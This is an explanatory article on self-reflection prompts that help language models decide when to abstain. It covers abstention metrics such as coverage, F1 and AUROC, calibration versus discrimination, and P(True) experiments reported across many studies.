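# Self-reflection prompts as a way for language models to decide whether to abstain from answering

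## What it means to abstain well, and how it is measured

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer almost any question fluently, and their wrong answers read much like their right ones. Abstention means declining to give an answer, for example by saying "I don't know", but it can also be partial. In their survey *Know Your Limits*, Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024) also count replies as abstention if they express uncertainty, or disclaim an answer and then offer one anyway. Most experiments still treat abstention as a yes-or-no decision, and the usual measures depend on that simplification.

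A self-reflection prompt tells a model to assess its own answer, or its chance of answering correctly, before the decision to answer or abstain. For example, *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) illustrates its test of factual knowledge with a question about the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton. The correct answer is 24.8. If a model's draft answer is 28.0, the prompt can continue with "The above answer is: A. True B. False", a line used in *Don't Hallucinate, Abstain* (Feng, Shi and colleagues, 2024). If the model picks B, the user sees "I don't know" instead of the wrong number. Other prompts put the assessment before the answer. *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) asked models to rate from 1 to 10 their confidence that they could solve a task, and then either to solve it or to output the word ABSTAIN.

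The method needs no training and no access to a model's internals. But the model might also have drafted 24.8, the correct answer, and then picked B, which would have withheld it from the user. Whether reflection helps depends on how often each outcome occurs.

### Two reasons to abstain

Sometimes a question has a correct answer and the model would get it wrong. Sometimes it has no determinate answer, so that any definite reply would be a mistake, whoever gave it. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, built pairs of questions to isolate each case. "When did the film *Casino Royale* come out?" is ambiguous, and specifying the 2006 film makes it clear. To produce a question beyond any model's knowledge, they took "Who wrote the novel *Pride and Prejudice*?" and swapped in an invented title, *Starlight Reverie*. The swap ensures that the model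 lacks the fact, though at a price: a novel that does not exist has no author, so the question arguably has no determinate answer either. (Both they and Wen and colleagues also treat harmful requests as a ground for refusal, but that decision turns on safety and has little to do with whether an answer would be correct.)

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a collection drawn from 20 datasets, sorts the cases that call for abstention into six overlapping kinds: nobody knows the answer, the question rests on a false premise, the answer may have changed since the model's training, the answer depends on personal viewpoint, the context leaves out a needed detail, or the user's intent is unclear. In one example, a dog owner whose vet has prescribed 5 mg/kg of prednisone asks how much to give but doesn't mention the dog's weight, so medical knowledge alone can't determine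 the dose. Questions whose answers may be out of date fit the list less well, because which questions qualify depends on when a given model's training ended.

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond "I Don't Know"* that the distinction has practical consequences. If the dog's weight is missing, the sensible next step is to ask for it, whereas if the model lacks a fact, the next step is to look it up. Their prompt told models to reason about whether the question was solvable and whether they could solve it, and then to answer, to output "Data Uncertain" if the question was at fault, or to output "Model Uncertain" if the model's ability was. The 18 models they tested separated the two kinds of uncertainty poorly. On knowledge-heavy tasks, Gemini 3 Flash scored 72.0 out of 100 at recognising defective questions and 29.0 at recognising its own limits, while the smaller Qwen3-8B scored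 69.8 and 4.0. Training a model to write out long reasoning did not reliably help. On reasoning tasks, the reasoning version of the largest Qwen3 model scored 0.0 at recognising its own limits, compared with 84.8 for the non-reasoning version, although it answered slightly more questions correctly.

The two reasons also call for different labels. Ambiguity depends on the question, so one label for the *Casino Royale* question works for every model. But models differ in whether they would get the coal question wrong, so the experimenter has to make each model answer it to find out. Bhattacharyya and colleagues therefore ran every question once with no option to abstain, and judged later abstentions against the result. Similarly, *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) counts an abstention as needless only if the model had answered that question correctly in a reference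 run.

Such a forced run only approximates what the model would have answered under the reflection prompt, because changing the prompt can change the answer. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), a study of open models, comparisons between the models' decisions and their self-assessments changed depending on how these missing answers were treated.

### The four outcomes

If we know whether a model would answer each question correctly, we can sort the questions into four groups by whether it would be right or wrong and whether it answers or abstains. Suppose a model would get 60 of 100 questions right if it had to answer them all. With a self-reflection prompt, it abstains on 30 questions, of which it would have got 20 wrong and 10 right.

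| | Would-be correct | Would-be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answered | 50 | 20 |
| Abstained | 10 | 20 |

All the common measures of a yes-or-no decision are ratios of these four numbers. Most of the definitions below follow Feng and colleagues.

| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Base accuracy | would-be correct, over all questions | 60/100 = 0.60 |
| Coverage | answered, over all questions | 70/100 = 0.70 |
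| Abstain accuracy | right decisions (correct answers plus abstentions on would-be errors), over all questions | 70/100 = 0.70 |
| Reliable accuracy | correct answers, over answered questions | 50/70 = 0.714 |
| Effective reliability | correct minus wrong answers, over all questions | 30/100 = 0.30 |
| Precision | abstentions on would-be errors, over all abstentions | 20/30 = 0.667 |
| Catch rate | abstentions on would-be errors, over all would-be errors | 20/40 = 0.50 |
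| False-alarm rate | abstentions on would-be correct answers, over all would-be correct answers | 10/60 = 0.167 |
| F1 | harmonic mean of precision and catch rate | 0.571 |

Coverage and abstain accuracy have the same value here by coincidence. Reliable accuracy matters most to someone reading the answers, since it gives the chance that an answer the model provides is right. But it ignores abstentions, so a model that answers one easy question correctly and abstains on 99 others scores a perfect 1.0. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026), a benchmark of questions in Arctic science, therefore interprets it together with the abstention rate.

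Effective reliability accounts for abstentions. It is the average score when a correct answer earns one point, an abstention zero and an error minus one. The Omniscience Index of Jackson and colleagues is the same quantity multiplied by 100, with partly correct answers counting as zero. Precision, catch rate and F1 treat abstention as a prediction that the model's answer would be wrong. Precision is the share of abstentions where the answer would have been wrong, and catch rate is the share of wrong answers that the model withheld by abstaining.

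Metric names in this literature can be misleading. Catch rate is usually called "abstention recall". Jackson and colleagues also report a "hallucination rate", which looks like the complement of catch rate but has a different denominator. They divide the wrong answers by all questions the model did not answer correctly, including abstentions on questions it could have got right. In the example, that gives 20/50, or 0.40, whereas the share of would-be errors that the model failed to catch is 20/40, or 0.50.

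Labels can change a result even more. Suppose all 100 questions have determinate answers, so a benchmark with fixed labels marks each one "should answer". The 20 well-judged abstentions then count as failures along with the 10 bad ones. Abstain accuracy drops from 0.70 to 0.50 and precision drops to zero, although the model's behaviour hasn't changed. Scores on benchmarks of defective questions are therefore not comparable with scores on benchmarks of hard questions, even when the metrics have the same name.

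### Never abstaining and always abstaining

A score of 0.70 means little until we compare it with what the model would score by always answering or always abstaining, two policies that require no self-assessment.

| Policy | Abstain accuracy | Reliable accuracy | Effective reliability | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never abstain | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Abstain as in the example | 0.70 | 0.714 | 0.30 | 0.571 |
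| Always abstain | 0.40 | undefined | 0 | 0.571 |

The model in the example beats the policy of answering everything on every measure. How general is that? Write a for base accuracy, d for catch rate and f for false-alarm rate. The model then answers correctly on a share a(1 − f) of all questions and wrongly on a share (1 − a)(1 − d), so that

reliable accuracy = a(1 − f) / (a(1 − f) + (1 − a)(1 − d)).

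Reliable accuracy exceeds a, the score for never abstaining, when 1 − f > a(1 − f) + (1 − a)(1 − d). Subtracting a(1 − f) from both sides and dividing by 1 − a leaves 1 − f > 1 − d, or d > f. Reliable accuracy therefore rises whenever the model abstains on a larger share of its would-be errors than of its would-be correct answers. Any self-assessment even slightly better than chance meets this condition.

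Abstain accuracy sets a harder one. It equals a(1 − f) + (1 − a)d, and it exceeds a only if

(1 − a)d > a·f.

In words, the abstentions on would-be errors must outnumber those on would-be correct answers, which is the same as a precision above one half. The example passes, with 0.20 against 0.10. Suppose a stronger model, one that would get 90 of 100 questions right, has the same d of 0.50 and f of 0.167. It avoids 5 of its 10 errors and loses 15 of its 90 correct answers. Reliable accuracy still improves, from 0.90 to 0.94, but abstain accuracy falls from 0.90 to 0.80. The better the model, the more exact its self-assessment must be for abstaining to beat answering everything by this measure. The catch rate has to be more than nine times the false-alarm rate at 90% base accuracy, and more than 99 times at 99%.

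The same condition governs effective reliability. Abstain accuracy always equals effective reliability plus the base error rate (0.30 + 0.40 in the example), so for one model on one set of questions the two measures rank all prompts alike. This relationship also weakens the claim by Feng and colleagues that abstain accuracy is independent of a model's underlying performance. A model that never abstains has an abstain accuracy equal to its base accuracy, which may partly explain the higher averages they found for stronger models. Both measures also penalize a lost correct answer as much as they reward an avoided error, and other weights may be more suitable for a hospital or a trivia app.

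F1 has a different weakness. In the last column of the table, a model that abstains on every question scores exactly as well as the one that chose its abstentions with some skill. Let q be the error rate, 1 − a. A model that always abstains has a catch rate of 1 and a precision of q, so its F1 is 2q/(1 + q), which is 0.571 when q is 0.40 and 0.947 when q is 0.90. A model that abstains at random on a share r of questions has an expected precision of q and a catch rate of r, so its F1 is roughly 2qr/(q + r). This increases with r, so on hard questions F1 can rise merely because a model abstains more.

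Bhattacharyya and colleagues tested Claude 4.5 Sonnet on the mathematics questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level problems. The model abstained on 0.6% of items when the prompt merely allowed it to, and on 67% when the prompt also asked how much effort the task would take. Accuracy on the answered items went from 4.1% to 3.1%. These rates imply that F1 rose from about 0.01 to about 0.78, while the model abstained on roughly three quarters of the few questions it would have got right and two thirds of those it would have got wrong. Refusing everything would have scored 0.98. The fall in accuracy means little because so few answers were correct, but there is no sign that the model got better at choosing which questions to answer. Pooled over all the hard tasks in the study, the same prompt raised reliable accuracy from 32.2% to 39.4%, so the mathematics result is stronger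 evidence that F1 can mislead than that the prompt fails.

Always abstaining can outscore real models on other measures too. It earns an Omniscience Index of 0, which Jackson and colleagues point out would have placed it fourth among the 36 models they tested in 2025. Even the model that abstained most attempted 42% of the questions. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* reports an earlier case study in which a correct answer earned 1 point, an error 0, and an abstention a stated amount between the two. When that amount was 0.75 or 0.9, all four frontier models scored below a policy of always abstaining.

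One remedy is to design the test so that a model scores zero if it always acts or always refuses. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for models that carry out tasks with software tools, pairs each task with a nearly identical one in which a single change makes acting wrong. A model gets credit only if it acts on the first task and abstains on the second, so a model that chooses at random can expect at most 25%. The best of 17 models scored 59.5%.

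### Discrimination and threshold

A decision to abstain depends on discrimination, which is how well the model's self-assessment separates its correct answers from its wrong ones, and on the threshold, which is the confidence level below which the model abstains. A prompt can improve discrimination or only move the threshold. For example, "Answer only if you are sure" may well make a model abstain more often without making it any better at telling which answers are wrong.

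The worked example shows how easily one can mistake a moved threshold for an improvement. If the threshold is raised so that the model abstains on 33 of its 40 would-be errors and 30 of its 60 would-be correct answers, reliable accuracy climbs from 0.714 to 0.81 and F1 from 0.571 to 0.64. But abstain accuracy drops from 0.70 to 0.63 and effective reliability from 0.30 to 0.23, and the model answers only 37 questions.

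Signal-detection theory separates discrimination from the threshold for abstaining. It assumes that the evidence for an error follows one bell curve on would-be wrong answers and another, of equal width, on would-be correct ones. Discrimination is the distance between the two curves in units of that width, estimated as z(d) − z(f), where z converts a proportion into the corresponding point on a standard bell curve. The threshold is at −½(z(d) + z(f)), and a lower value means the model abstains more readily. In the example, the change lowers the threshold from 0.48 to −0.47 but barely affects discrimination, which goes from 0.97 to 0.93.

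Real models can also discriminate about equally well but have very different thresholds. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared two small models on a test of when to call a software tool. Gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had nearly the same balanced accuracy (the average of their success on cases that called for the tool and on cases that did not), at 0.65 and 0.64. Yet Gemma rarely called the tool, even when it should have, while Phi called it on most examples, so their thresholds needed opposite corrections. In a separate test, the same researchers found that nearly all the models that were too reluctant to act remained so when the question was rephrased in five ways. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) reports that, for refusals of unsafe requests, system prompts change the threshold, which it calls response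 bias, more than they change discrimination. Neither study concerns doubts about a factual answer, so they only suggest how a prompt might affect abstention in that case.

If the model gives a rating or probability instead of just a decision, discrimination can be measured without fixing a threshold. The standard measure is AUROC, the area under the curve that plots catch rate against false-alarm rate as the threshold varies across the whole scale. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 means the ratings separate correct from wrong answers no better than chance, and 1 means they separate them perfectly. Under the bell-curve assumption, the model in the worked example would have an AUROC of about 0.75.

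Calibration is distinct from discrimination, though people often confuse the two. A model is well calibrated if the probabilities it states match how often its answers are correct. For example, about 80% of the answers it rates at 80% should be right. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups answers into bands by stated confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each band, weighted by the number of answers in the band.

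A model that answers 60% of questions correctly and always reports a confidence of 60% is perfectly calibrated on average, but its confidence is useless for deciding when to abstain, since its AUROC is 0.5. A model that reports 99% for every correct answer and 98% for every wrong one has a perfect AUROC and terrible calibration. The second fault is easier to repair, because abstaining below a threshold between 98% and 99% would prevent every error, though a threshold fixed in advance at 80% would prevent none.

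Wen and colleagues conclude from their survey that no single metric captures all aspects of performance, and they recommend reporting task accuracy, abstention quality, coverage and the trade-off between them. The most informative test of a self-reflection prompt is to compare it, at equal coverage, with a prompt that merely permits the model to abstain. If the self-reflection prompt still yields more correct answers, it has helped the model distinguish the questions it would answer correctly from those it would get wrong. If the advantage disappears at equal coverage, a stricter threshold for answering would have worked as well.

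## Asking the model whether the answer it has just given is true

In the simplest form of self-reflection prompting, a program asks a model whether its own draft answer is true, as in the coal coke example. The program first sends the question alone and collects the draft, say 28.0. It then sends the question and the draft together and asks the model to choose between A (True) and B (False). The user sees the draft if the model picks A, and "I don't know" if it picks B.

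Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) introduced this method in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They point out that a language model has no explicit way to distinguish its own text from text that someone else put in the prompt. The question is therefore about the world (is 28.0 the right figure?) and not about the model's state of mind. It can still expose an error, because a model may produce 28.0 as its best guess but, when asked, give it a low chance of being right.

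### Reading the verdict as a word or as a probability

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and before each one it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. If the prompt stops just where the verdict should come, a program can read the probabilities of A and B directly instead of waiting for a letter. Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler (2026), in *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence*, give the usual formula:

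P(True) = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)).

Suppose the model gives A a probability of 0.54 and B a probability of 0.36, with the remaining 0.10 spread over other tokens. P(True) is then 0.54/(0.54 + 0.36), or 0.60. A program that takes the more likely letter gets "True" and shows the answer, while one that abstains when P(True) is below 0.7 withholds it.

The same word can correspond to several tokens, such as "True", "TRUE" and "True" with a space in front, and a program that looks up only one of them may miss much of the probability. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) adds up the probabilities of each answer's variants before comparing the totals.

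Taking the likelier letter fixes the threshold at 0.5. A draft with a P(True) of 0.51 then gets the same treatment as one with 0.99, and we can't be stricter with the first. The size of the loss depends on how the probabilities are distributed. If we treat a one-word verdict as a rating with two levels, its AUROC is ½ + (d − f)/2, where d is the catch rate and f is the false-alarm rate, because answers with the same verdict tie. In the 100-question example, the AUROC is 0.67, compared with the earlier estimate of about 0.75 for the ratings behind those verdicts.

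The loss can be far worse than that if most of the probabilities fall on one side of 0.5, as they did in the first experiments.

### The first experiments

Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, tested four models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). These were pure language models, trained to continue text, not to chat or follow instructions.

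"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" turned to the true/false question after another approach had failed. Its largest models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions when the prompt showed the options with letters. But a model could choose sensibly by comparing the options, without knowing whether any of them was correct. The paper therefore replaced the last option of each question with "none of the above". Accuracy and calibration both fell sharply. Even the 52-billion-parameter model chose the new option too rarely, and including 5 or 20 worked examples in the prompt did not fix the bias. This is a problem for abstention, because a model should choose "none of the above" when all its candidate answers are wrong.

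Asking about one option at a time worked better. The researchers paired each question with either its correct answer or a randomly chosen wrong one, and asked the models whether it was true. The largest model was well calibrated on this task except at the extremes, where it was overconfident.

They then asked the models the same question about their own drafts. The prompt repeats the original question, gives the draft after the label "Proposed Answer:", and continues "Is the proposed answer: (A) True (B) False". It ends with the unfinished line "The proposed answer is:", and P(True) comes from the probabilities the model gives to A and B as the next letter. The drafts came from five tasks: trivia questions (TriviaQA), filling in a missing word in a passage (Lambada), arithmetic, grade-school mathematics problems (GSM8k), and writing short Python functions that pass a set of tests (HumanEval).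 On the mathematics problems, the models judged the complete written solution, not just the final number.

With no examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and typically close to 50%. Adding twenty examples of questions, drafts and correct verdicts made it fairly well calibrated. The examples improved AUROC much less, so they mostly corrected the scale and left the models about as good as before at telling right drafts from wrong ones. Someone who only wants to abstain on the worst answers could get most of the same benefit by moving the threshold. Unlike the bare prompt, both methods need some questions with known answers.

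On arithmetic, the largest model gave correct drafts a noticeably higher P(True) than wrong ones, but nearly all the drafts scored above 0.5. A program that used only the verdict would have accepted almost every draft, while one that used the probability could have set a higher threshold to help separate correct drafts from wrong ones. The paper labels the arithmetic result "zero-shot", although the prompt contained six fixed examples.

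Showing the model five sampled answers before asking about one of them improved self-evaluation further, substantially on tasks with short answers and less on code and mathematics, where the answers are long. In one of the paper's examples, the question is who was the third president of the United States. The prompt lists James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson, John Adams, Jefferson again and George Washington as "brainstormed ideas", and the model is then asked whether James Monroe is right. The samples also change what the prompt measures, because seeing Jefferson twice and Monroe once gives the model evidence about how consistently it answers, in addition to whatever it can tell by examining Monroe's name.

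For the 52-billion-parameter model, drafts with a P(True) above 0.5 were far more likely to be correct than drafts in general, and this gap grew with model size. Kadavath and colleagues took this as a sign that models improve faster at checking answers than at producing them. The result shows that P(True) helped separate correct drafts from incorrect ones, but not that abstaining whenever it fell below 0.5 was a good policy. Any self-assessment better than chance raises reliable accuracy (accuracy on the questions the model answers), no matter how many correct answers the model withholds.

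The models also found their own drafts harder to judge than answers that people had written for multiple-choice tests. The researchers suggest that a model's own samples may lie close to its boundary between valid and invalid answers, or that the model may be overconfident about them. A cross-test, in which models of each size judged drafts by models of every other size, narrows this down a little. Drafts from smaller models were always easier to classify, whatever the size of the judge. Even the smallest model found its own drafts easier to judge than the largest model's. The difficulty therefore depended more on which model wrote the draft than on whether the judge had written it, probably because weaker models make more obvious mistakes. A model that reflects on its own drafts still always has to judge errors made by a model as capable as itself.

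Kadavath and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment relevant to later chat models, which developers usually train further with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method that rewards replies people prefer. They found an RLHF model badly miscalibrated, but dividing the logarithms of its probabilities by 2.5 and rescaling them largely fixed the problem on three tests. For a two-way choice, that adjustment turns a probability of 0.99 into 0.86. It keeps the answers in the same order, so AUROC stays the same.

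### Choosing among several drafts

In open-ended answering, the obvious measure of confidence is the probability that the model assigned to the draft as it wrote it. The logarithm of this sequence likelihood is the sum of the log-probabilities of the tokens:

log p(y | x) = Σ log p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x),

where x is the question and y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the answer. Every extra token lowers the sum, so a full sentence scores worse than a single word with the same meaning. Dividing by the number of tokens removes the bias towards short answers, but the result still measures how predictable the wording is, and a popular misconception can be very predictable.

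*Self-Evaluation Improves Selective Generation in Large Language Models* (Ren, Zhao et al., 2023) compares sequence likelihood with two forms of self-evaluation. In both, the model samples four answers to the question and a program removes duplicates. "Sample and Select" lists the remaining answers as lettered options (A to D), asks the model for the best one, and uses the log-probability of the chosen letter as the confidence score. "Sample and Eval" asks about each answer separately, with the options Yes and No, and uses the probability of Yes. This is P(True) with a broader criterion. The prompt asks whether the answer is "factual, informative, unbiased, and safe", so a true answer might still get a No for being uninformative.

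The score from Sample and Select is hard to compare across questions. If two of the four answers are correct, the probability is split between them, so the score is low even though the model has done well. If all four are wrong, one is still selected, and its score is higher than it should be. The order of the options can also shift the score, although averaging over all orders made little difference to the results. To handle cases where all four answers are wrong, Ren and colleagues added "None of the above" as a fifth option and treated a high probability for it as a reason to doubt the selected answer.

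Their hybrid algorithm uses the comparison to choose an answer and the separate question to score it:

1. Sample several answers and add "None of the above" to the list.
2. Ask the model to choose, and record the probability of each letter.
3. Keep the sampled answer with the highest probability, and set aside the probability of "None of the above".
4. Ask the model about the chosen answer on its own, and record the probability of Yes.
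5. Subtract the probability of "None of the above" from the probability of Yes. The result is the confidence score, and the program abstains if it is too low.

Kapikiran and colleagues give an example in which GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, was asked which US state produces the most peaches. Three of the four sampled answers were variants of California, which is correct, and the other was Georgia, a common misconception. The model chose a California answer and gave "None of the above" a probability of about 0.001. When asked about each answer separately, it gave Yes a probability of 0.98 or 0.99 for each California answer and 0.42 for Georgia. The hybrid score for the chosen answer is therefore about 0.99.

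Ren and colleagues tested Google's PaLM 2 and OpenAI's GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Their "calibration-AUC" is AUROC multiplied by 100, so it measures discrimination despite its name.

| Confidence score | PaLM 2 accuracy (%) | PaLM 2 calibration-AUC | GPT-3 accuracy (%) | GPT-3 calibration-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence likelihood | 48.2 | 39.8 | 67.2 | 40.5 |
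| Likelihood per token | 52.8 | 50.1 | 67.2 | 42.1 |
| Sample and Select | 58.3 | 53.2 | 72.2 | 48.0 |
| Sample and Select with "None of the above" | 58.1 | 72.6 | – | – |
| Sample and Eval | 59.1 | 73.8 | 67.8 | 48.5 |
| Sample and Eval with other candidates shown | 59.0 | 68.8 | 68.5 | 51.4 |
| Hybrid | 58.3 | 73.8 | 72.2 | 51.7 |
| Hybrid with "None of the above" | 58.1 | 75.3 | – | – |

Accuracy varies because each score also selects which of the four answers to give. For PaLM 2, sequence likelihood tended to give wrong answers higher scores than right ones. Asking the model whether a single answer was true raised the AUC from 39.8 to 73.8. The full hybrid reached 75.3, but the standard error on 817 questions is close to 2 points, so its lead over the single-answer question is too small to rely on.

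Adding the "None of the above" option had the largest effect of any single change, raising the AUROC of Sample and Select from 53.2 to 72.6 with almost no change in accuracy. This is compatible with the bias that Kadavath and colleagues found against that option, because a model can choose it far too rarely and still give it a slightly higher probability on the questions it gets wrong. AUROC depends only on how those probabilities are ranked. A system that abstained only when the model chose "None of the above" would hardly ever abstain, but the option's probability separates right answers from wrong ones fairly well.

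GPT-3 answered more of the questions correctly than PaLM 2, but with Sample and Eval it scored 48.5, no better than guessing. Its best score was 51.7. A model can therefore be better at a task yet unable to tell which of its answers are wrong, at least when asked with this prompt. PaLM 2 was also weak at evaluating its own summaries of Reddit posts, where asking about a single summary scored 52.3 and no method exceeded 55.2. The quality labels for that task came from a trained scoring model that agreed with human raters only 71% of the time, which would make any real ability look weaker. On TruthfulQA, the ranking of the methods stayed much the same after PaLM 2 had criticised and revised its answers.

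Kapikiran and colleagues tested these schemes again in 2026 on five newer models and three question sets. For the largest and smallest models, adding "None of the above" improved AUROC in 11 of 12 comparisons, so this benefit seems reliable. The full hybrid beat the plain true/false question in 10 of 15 combinations of model and question set, but for GPT-4.1 on TruthfulQA the plain question had the higher AUROC, 0.71 against 0.63. Showing the other candidates while asking about one of them raised AUROC in seven combinations and lowered it in eight. The gain Kadavath and colleagues got from showing a model its other samples therefore seems to depend on the model, the task or the examples in the prompt.

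### When the interface hides the probabilities

The GPT-3 columns have gaps because OpenAI's interface returned probabilities for only the five most likely tokens. Several of those could be variants of the same letter, which left no probability for "None of the above". The interface returned no probabilities for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at the time, so Ren and colleagues could not test them.

A program that receives only the word "True" or "False" cannot rank answers that received the same verdict or correct for poor calibration. It can change how often the model abstains only by rewording the prompt, which has unpredictable effects on which answers the model withholds. Asking for the verdict many times can recover some of the lost information. If the interface samples from the model's unaltered probabilities, the share of "True" replies estimates P(True). This estimate is rough, since twenty replies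 give a standard error of 0.11 when the true value is 0.5, and it requires twenty calls instead of one.

A simpler substitute is to ask the model to state the probability as a number. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) and *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) both do this and keep the name P(True), although they measure verbalized confidence in a finished draft. A program can apply a threshold to the number, but the number is not guaranteed to match the probability the model would assign to the word "True".

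The confidence a model states also depends on how the prompt is worded. Meyer and colleagues kept each answer fixed and asked for the confidence again, once with a paraphrased prompt and once by asking for the probability that the answer was wrong. For between 4% and 9% of the answers, the new wording alone moved the confidence across a threshold of 0.8. Wording can also affect token probabilities. Phalod compared a plain verification prompt with one that described the task as auditing an answer. On TruthfulQA, the AUROC of one small model was 0.55 with the plain prompt and 0.62 with the auditing prompt, but for most models on a test of science questions the choice of prompt hardly mattered.

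### Whether larger models still judge themselves better

In tests from 2022, larger models were better at evaluating their own answers in almost every comparison. Later tests within a single model family had more mixed results. All the figures below are AUROCs for a question asked about a finished draft.

| Test | Models, from smaller to larger | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge, science questions (Phalod) | Qwen2.5 1.5B, 7B | 0.765, 0.886 |
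| TruthfulQA, multiple choice (Phalod) | Qwen2.5 1.5B, 7B | 0.548, 0.667 |
| SciQ, science questions (Mbacke and colleagues) | GPT-4.1 nano, mini, full | 0.769, 0.837, 0.895 |
| CommonsenseQA (Mbacke and colleagues) | GPT-4.1 nano, mini, full | 0.626, 0.697, 0.743 |
| Natural Questions, real web searches (Mbacke and colleagues) | GPT-4.1 nano, mini, full | 0.734, 0.703, 0.715 |
| SimpleQA, short factual questions (Mbacke and colleagues) | GPT-4.1 nano, mini, full | 0.644, 0.640, 0.632 |

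The larger version was better at judging its answers on the first four tests, which are multiple-choice, but size made no clear difference on the last two, where the model had to recall a fact unaided. The format cannot be the whole explanation, because the 2022 experiments did find improvement on open trivia questions. On SimpleQA, calibration got worse with size, with a calibration error of 0.325 for GPT-4.1 and 0.056 for the nano version.

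The best result in the table is for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on ARC-Challenge, with an AUROC near 0.9. If the model keeps only the half of its answers with the highest P(True), its error rate drops from 39.8% to 12.1%. This withholds about 85% of its wrong answers and 27% of its correct ones, and raises abstain accuracy from 0.60 to 0.78. However, the set-up may make the method look better than it is. Phalod's program took the option whose wording had the highest likelihood per token as the model's answer, instead of letting the model answer freely. Errors introduced by such a rule are easier to detect than errors that reflect what the model has learned. On TruthfulQA, where the wrong options are popular misconceptions, keeping the half of the answers with the highest P(True) reduced the error rate only from 47% to 35%.

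Comparisons between model families give little support to the idea that size determines how well the method works. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B is about as large as the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, but its AUROC in Phalod's default test was 0.46 on ARC-Challenge and 0.49 on TruthfulQA. In the study by Kapikiran and colleagues, GPT-4.1 answered 42% of a set of medical exam questions correctly and the 3-billion-parameter Ministral answered 20% correctly, yet P(True) had an AUROC of 0.64 for GPT-4.1 and 0.65 for Ministral. Ministral's AUROC was slightly higher than GPT-4.1's on general academic questions and much lower on TruthfulQA, at 0.57 against 0.71.

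In the same study, P(True) had an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.51 on all three sets of questions for GPT-OSS-120B, the largest of the study's open models. But when the same evaluation prompt was applied to the best of four sampled answers, the same model had an AUROC of 0.65 on TruthfulQA and 0.62 on the medical questions, so it is probably not completely unable to judge its answers. The scores near 0.5 could have a technical cause, since they would also result if nearly all the probabilities were tied, for instance because they had rounded to the same value. GPT-OSS-120B and the DeepSeek model are also both reasoning models, trained to write out long reasoning before they answer. Reading the probability of a verdict given without any reasoning may suit them badly, although neither study tests this.

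Results on tables of data were poorer still. Voss (2026), in *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering*, had models answer a question about a table and then asked them in a separate turn whether the answer was correct. On WikiTableQuestions, which is built from Wikipedia tables, the three models tested had AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.61. On the harder TableBench, the AUROC was 0.42 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4o. The Gemini figure is reliably below 0.5, so the model tended to rate its wrong answers higher than its right ones, and abstaining at low ratings would have made its remaining answers less accurate. Voss does not specify whether the ratings came from token probabilities or stated numbers, so the study is weaker evidence about P(True) in the strict sense.

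The highest scores come from the newest models, but also from the smallest sample. Meyer and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash to state the probability that their answers to 99 trivia questions were correct, and found AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.92. Claude made only eight errors and DeepSeek nine, so one or two different answers could change these figures a lot. The answer key also had to be corrected first, because four of the 14 DeepSeek answers that automatic scoring had marked wrong were right. Such mistakes make self-evaluation look worse than it is, because a model that is justifiably confident in a correct answer appears overconfident. Many larger studies score answers automatically and do not check each apparent error by hand.

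Calibration has changed more consistently than discrimination. The pure language models of 2022 gave most of their drafts a P(True) near 50% when the prompt contained no examples. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports that newer models from several families separated their right and wrong answers well on trivia and mathematics, but their probabilities tended towards 0% or 100%. Kadavath and colleagues saw something similar in their RLHF model, and a similar adjustment can help. Mbacke and colleagues used questions with known answers to rescale GPT-4.1's stated confidence, which reduced the calibration error from 0.322 to 0.016 on Natural Questions but only from 0.325 to 0.183 on SimpleQA. A threshold of 0.5 or 0.8 therefore has no fixed meaning across models or tasks.

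Larger models may still be getting better at checking even if their AUROC stays flat. A stronger model no longer makes the easy mistakes, and those that remain are harder to detect, as the 2022 cross-test suggested. Testing whether checking itself improves would require giving all the models the same drafts to judge. Abstention, however, depends on how well a model can spot its own remaining errors. The more accurate a model is, the harder it is for abstaining to beat answering everything, so a model that becomes more accurate while its AUROC stays the same gains less and less from asking itself whether its answer is true.

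## Asking the model to assess itself before it answers

A prompt can also have the model estimate its chance of answering correctly before it drafts anything. For the coal coke question, the model would estimate how likely it is to give the right heating value, then answer or abstain. It has no draft answer of 28.0 to check, so it must base its estimate on the question alone, which calls for a precise figure on an obscure industrial subject.

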